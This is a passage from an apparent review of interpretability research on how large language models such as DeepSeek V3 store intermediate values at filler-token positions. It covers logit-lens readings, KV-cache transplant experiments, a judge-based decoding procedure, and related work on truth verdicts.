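The first evidence about the filler positions comes from attention weights, which Brauer and colleagues measured in DeepSeek V3 on one-fact addition. The answer position always gives most of its attention to the instructions and solved examples. Without filler, its attention to the question peaks at 15.8%, at layer 40 of 61. With filler, it gives the question only 3% to 4% at that layer. The filler receives 13% with ten tokens and 18% with a hundred.

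The filler tokens in turn give 5% to 12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and later filler tokens give 19% to 23% to earlier ones at layer 40. Information therefore seems to pass from the question through the filler to the answer position. But attention weights show only where a position attends, and the remaining 3% to 4% might still carry all the information the model needs. The researchers did not test this by blocking either route.

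### Two facts and their sum

They then applied the logit lens to two-fact addition and looked only at number tokens. For each layer and position, they counted how often the highest-ranked number was exactly the first fact, the second fact or the sum. The table shows the layer and position where each appeared most often in DeepSeek V3, over the 244 questions it answered correctly with ten dots.

| Number | In the example | Most readable position | Layer | Top-ranked number |
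|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fact | 93 | The label "Filler:" | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second fact | 5 | A dot | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | 98 | Answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

The first fact named in the question appears at the start of the filler region, and the second appears further along. Without filler, both facts are only weakly readable at the answer position and are not clearly separated. The first fact is most readable at a label rather than a dot, so ordinary suffix tokens can also hold retrieved information.

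The figure for the sum is less informative than the other two because the table includes only correct answers, and the right answer should already rank near the top one layer before the output. The sum also appears in the last layers just before the answer position, though much less reliably than the facts do. Combining the readings from the whole filler region placed the sum among the top two numbers for only 21.7% of the correct answers. DeepSeek V3 may therefore retrieve the facts largely at the filler positions and add them mostly at the end, much as Llama-3-8B can do mental arithmetic at the last token.

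The readings came from a copy of the model with weights compressed to 4 bits. The original 8-bit version gave nearly the same results, except that the best position for the second fact moved by four tokens. A Jacobian lens, which accounts for the average effect of changes at one layer on the final layer, gave the same best positions as the logit lens and percentages within two points of it.

### Replacing the cached states

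The lens decodes 93 and 5 at the filler positions. To test whether the model uses what is stored there, Brauer and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3 on two prompts, a donor and a target. They copied the donor's keys and values at the filler positions into the target's KV cache at every layer, left the target's question in place, and let the model predict the next token.

In one-fact addition, the target and donor prompts give the same number but require different facts. For example, if the target is neptunium plus 40 and the donor is boron plus 40, the right answer is 133 and the donor's answer is 45. Over 500 pairs with 100 dots, the transplant moved the donor's answer from about rank 96 to rank 11 among all possible next tokens. On equations, over 409 pairs with the same arithmetic but different values, the donor's answer moved from rank 236 to rank 15.

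At rank 11, the donor's answer still scores below ten other tokens. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of the one-fact pairs, and in 22% of those where the donor had been right and the target wrong. It did so in only 6.4% of the equation pairs. The transplant changed the model's answer in 34.7% of the equation pairs, usually to a number that belonged to neither prompt. In the other 65%, the answer stayed the same even though all the filler states came from another problem. In those cases, the answer position must have another source of information, most likely the question itself.

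The filler's content therefore influences the answer but often does not determine it. The transplants also do not show how much of the accuracy gain depends on that content. Measuring this would require blocking attention from the filler to the question, as in the control on Qwen3-235B, and checking whether DeepSeek V3's accuracy on one-fact addition fell from 72% back towards 54%.

A transplant might also disturb the model in some general way that happens to favour the donor's answer. An experiment on two-fact addition tests for this. For example, the target prompt might ask for the sum of the atomic numbers of neptunium and boron, and the donor prompt for that of uranium and boron, which is 97. Only the first fact differs. The researchers used 50 dots, which made 53 positions with the surrounding labels. They selected the positions where, in at least one layer, the lens ranked the differing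 fact first among numbers in more than 15% of correct examples. Then they transplanted either only those positions or only the rest.

| Fact that differs | Positions replaced | Donor's answer rises by | Model gives donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 ranks | 7.4% |
| First | 12 where the lens finds it | 65 ranks | 4.4% |
| First | The other 41 | 12 ranks | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 ranks | 2.8% |
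| Second | 16 where the lens finds it | 49 ranks | 1.1% |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 ranks | 0.2% |

Replacing the 12 selected positions had more than five times the effect of replacing the other 41, whereas the effect of a general disturbance should grow with the number of positions replaced. This is the study's best evidence that the lens readings point to states the model uses. The result depends somewhat on the selection threshold, because stricter thresholds of 20% and 30% yielded fewer positions and captured less of the effect.

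Like any patch, the transplant copies everything at the chosen positions. The filler states might therefore carry the name "uranium" as well as the number 92, and the answer position could look up the number from the name. The equation task gives clearer evidence. Its prompts give a starting value $x$, and the model must compute a second value $y$ from it. Pooled over the filler, $y$ was among the top two numbers in 82% of correct answers, and $x$ in only 2%. In this task, the filler mainly holds a value the model has computed rather than a copy of the one in the prompt.

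### Decoding the filler without knowing the answer

All of these readings required knowing which number to look for. Brauer and colleagues also built a procedure for someone who has only the hidden states:

1. Run the model on many questions and save the hidden states at every layer and filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens in the upper half of the network. From each token's probability, subtract its average probability at the same layer and position over all the questions.
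3. Add up the differences over layers and positions, and keep the 50 tokens with the highest totals.
4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask which numbers or concepts the first model was thinking about. The judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

The score of token $t$ for question $q$ is in essence

$$S_q(t) = \sum_{\ell,\,p}\left[P_q(t \mid \ell, p) - \bar P(t \mid \ell, p)\right]$$

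where $P_q(t \mid \ell, p)$ is the probability that the lens gives the token at layer $\ell$ and position $p$, and $\bar P$ is the average. Subtracting the average removes tokens that score highly whatever the question, such as "Answer". It can also remove useful ones. When the filler is a count, digits score highly for every question, and the subtraction lowered one judge's success on two-fact addition.

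The paper prints the start of one list, evidently for a question about neptunium and boron. The top ten tokens include the Chinese character for boron, "Neptune", "93", "5" and "Np", the symbol for neptunium, along with irrelevant ones such as "filler". The next table shows how often the procedure recovered the intermediate value, counting only questions the model answered correctly. For two-fact addition, the procedure had to recover both facts. Haiku and Sonnet are two of Anthropic's Claude models.

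| Task | Model | Top two tokens, no judge | Haiku's top two guesses | Sonnet's top two guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
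| Equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 82% to 94% comes from the last column. To test whether the judge could score well by guessing typical answers, the researchers gave it the token list from a different question, and its success fell to between 0% and about 3%.

Two further controls on two-fact addition with DeepSeek V3 test what Sonnet contributes as the judge. When the list contained only numbers, Sonnet found both facts 36.4% of the time, about the same rate as taking the top two tokens without a judge. When the list kept its words but had random numbers in place of the two correct ones, Sonnet still found both facts 39.2% of the time. The researchers conclude that Sonnet selects numbers already in the list rather than generating them. That is mostly right, but in many of the cases where the correct numbers were missing, Sonnet could apparently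 work them out from the names of the elements.

Those names are in the question, so finding "neptunium" at a dot shows only that attention has copied it there. The results without a judge are therefore more reliable evidence of computation, especially the 82.1% on equations, where the prompt contains neither the target nor any names that could help.

### Wrong answers have the facts but not the sum

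When DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2 got a two-fact question wrong, both facts usually still showed up in the filler under the lens. With ten dots and no judge, both were in the top two more often for wrong answers than for right ones (55% against 34% in DeepSeek V3, 82% against 72% in Kimi K2). The correct sum reached the top two in only 2.0% of DeepSeek V3's wrong answers, against 21.7% of its right ones, and in only 0.7% of Kimi K2's wrong answers, against 11.2% of its right ones.

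These two differences are connected. When the model answers correctly, 98 competes with the facts, 93 and 5, for the top two places. If the model never forms 98, the facts reach those places more easily, so their higher score doesn't mean that the model retrieved them better.

Brauer and colleagues infer that the model retrieves the facts but fails to add them. But their lens results don't distinguish a missing addition from a faulty one, because they looked only for the correct sum. If the model had computed 97 at the last dots, they would still have counted the sum as missing. Looking for the number the model gave would separate the two cases. Either way, the error lies in the addition, and wrong answers without filler show the same pattern. Filler therefore doesn't fix the most common point of failure, which may be why it helps DeepSeek V3 so little on this task.

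Retrieval itself sometimes fails on the letter task. For questions about capitals, the city's name was in the top two in 58% of DeepSeek V3's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. For Kimi K2, the figures were 57% and 42%.

### Dots compared with written steps

A row of dots could in principle hold the steps that the model would otherwise write out. In one of the equation prompts, the given value is 50, the intermediate values are 100, 79 and 158, and the answer is 129. Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 on 500 such problems without filler, with 25 dots and with written reasoning.

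Without filler, the values become readable at the answer position in a single pass, starting with the first values in earlier layers and ending with the answer in later ones. With dots, they appear in the same order of layers but are spread over the filler positions. With written reasoning, each value becomes readable just before the model writes it. The computation at the dots therefore looks more like the model's usual single pass spread over more positions than like a hidden chain of thought. This fits the rule that filler allows more parallel computation but adds hardly any sequential steps. The comparison is visual and covers one task, and the researchers don't claim that it proves a difference in method.

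A written value also controls what follows much more directly than filler does. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write out long multiplications, then replaced single numbers in its working. When they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, the model continued with 59471 instead of 59451, as the altered digit required. The method failed mostly where the model took a shortcut, such as copying a number it was supposed to multiply by 1. Changing a written digit usually changes the later steps, whereas transplanting an entire row of dots left most of DeepSeek V3's answers to equations unchanged. Baherwani and colleagues likewise note that filler can't match the accuracy of written reasoning.

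### A verdict of one bit

Much of this evidence depends on the intermediate values being distinctive. If "93" is the top decoded token at a dot after a question about neptunium, it is unlikely to be there by chance. A verdict on "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is less distinctive because it has only two possible values, and both words probably occur in the instructions and solved examples of every prompt. The decoding procedure might still recover "United States", which is needed to judge the statement but doesn't appear in it. But that would show only that the model had retrieved Chicago's country, not that it had compared it with Canada.

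The controls would also be much weaker. A judge given another statement's token list would be right about half the time instead of almost never. A transplant that merely disrupted the model's processing could produce the donor's verdict in up to half of the pairs. An experimenter would have to compare how often donors with the same verdict and donors with the opposite verdict change the answer.

Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026), in *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, show how a lens can mislead when the target is a verdict. They gave Qwen3.5-4B 20 true claims, each supported by one source and either confirmed or denied by a second, weaker one. The prompts ended with "Therefore, the claim that … is". Even when both sources agreed, words like "false" had several hundred times more probability under a Jacobian lens than in plain factual prompts, because that ending invites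 a judgment of either kind. Only the balance between the two sets of words was informative:

$$B = \log_{10} P(\text{"false" words}) - \log_{10} P(\text{"true" words})$$

$B$ was positive for 18 of the 20 claims when the second source denied them and negative for 17 when the source confirmed them. Since every claim was true, $B$ here follows what the second source said rather than whether the claim is correct. The study is small and includes no interventions.

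A verdict may also be present without appearing as either answer word. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a direction for detected errors whose top tokens under the logit lens include "Nope" and "Wait". *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026) finds that a probe succeeds on video models where a lens fails, and interprets this to mean that the information is present but not yet in the form of an answer.

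Even a component that promotes "true" or "false" may not support the model's verdict. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied true/false judgments in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They replaced the activations of one neuron in Llama-3-8B, and two in each of the other models, with those from a matching statement with the opposite truth value. This removed 53% to 57% of the model's margin between True and False. Of 81 downstream components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsehood, 52 worked against the signal from these neurons.

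Interventions are therefore more informative than reading tokens for detecting a verdict at the dots. One could replace the activations at the dots in the prompt about Chicago with those from "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and see whether the answer changes to TRUE. But even if it did, those activations might carry only "Toronto", or its country, and leave the comparison to the answer position. Adding Marks and Tegmark's averaged truth direction at the dots would avoid this problem. As at the full stop, though, a changed answer would show only that such a signal can influence the answer, not that the model normally puts one there.
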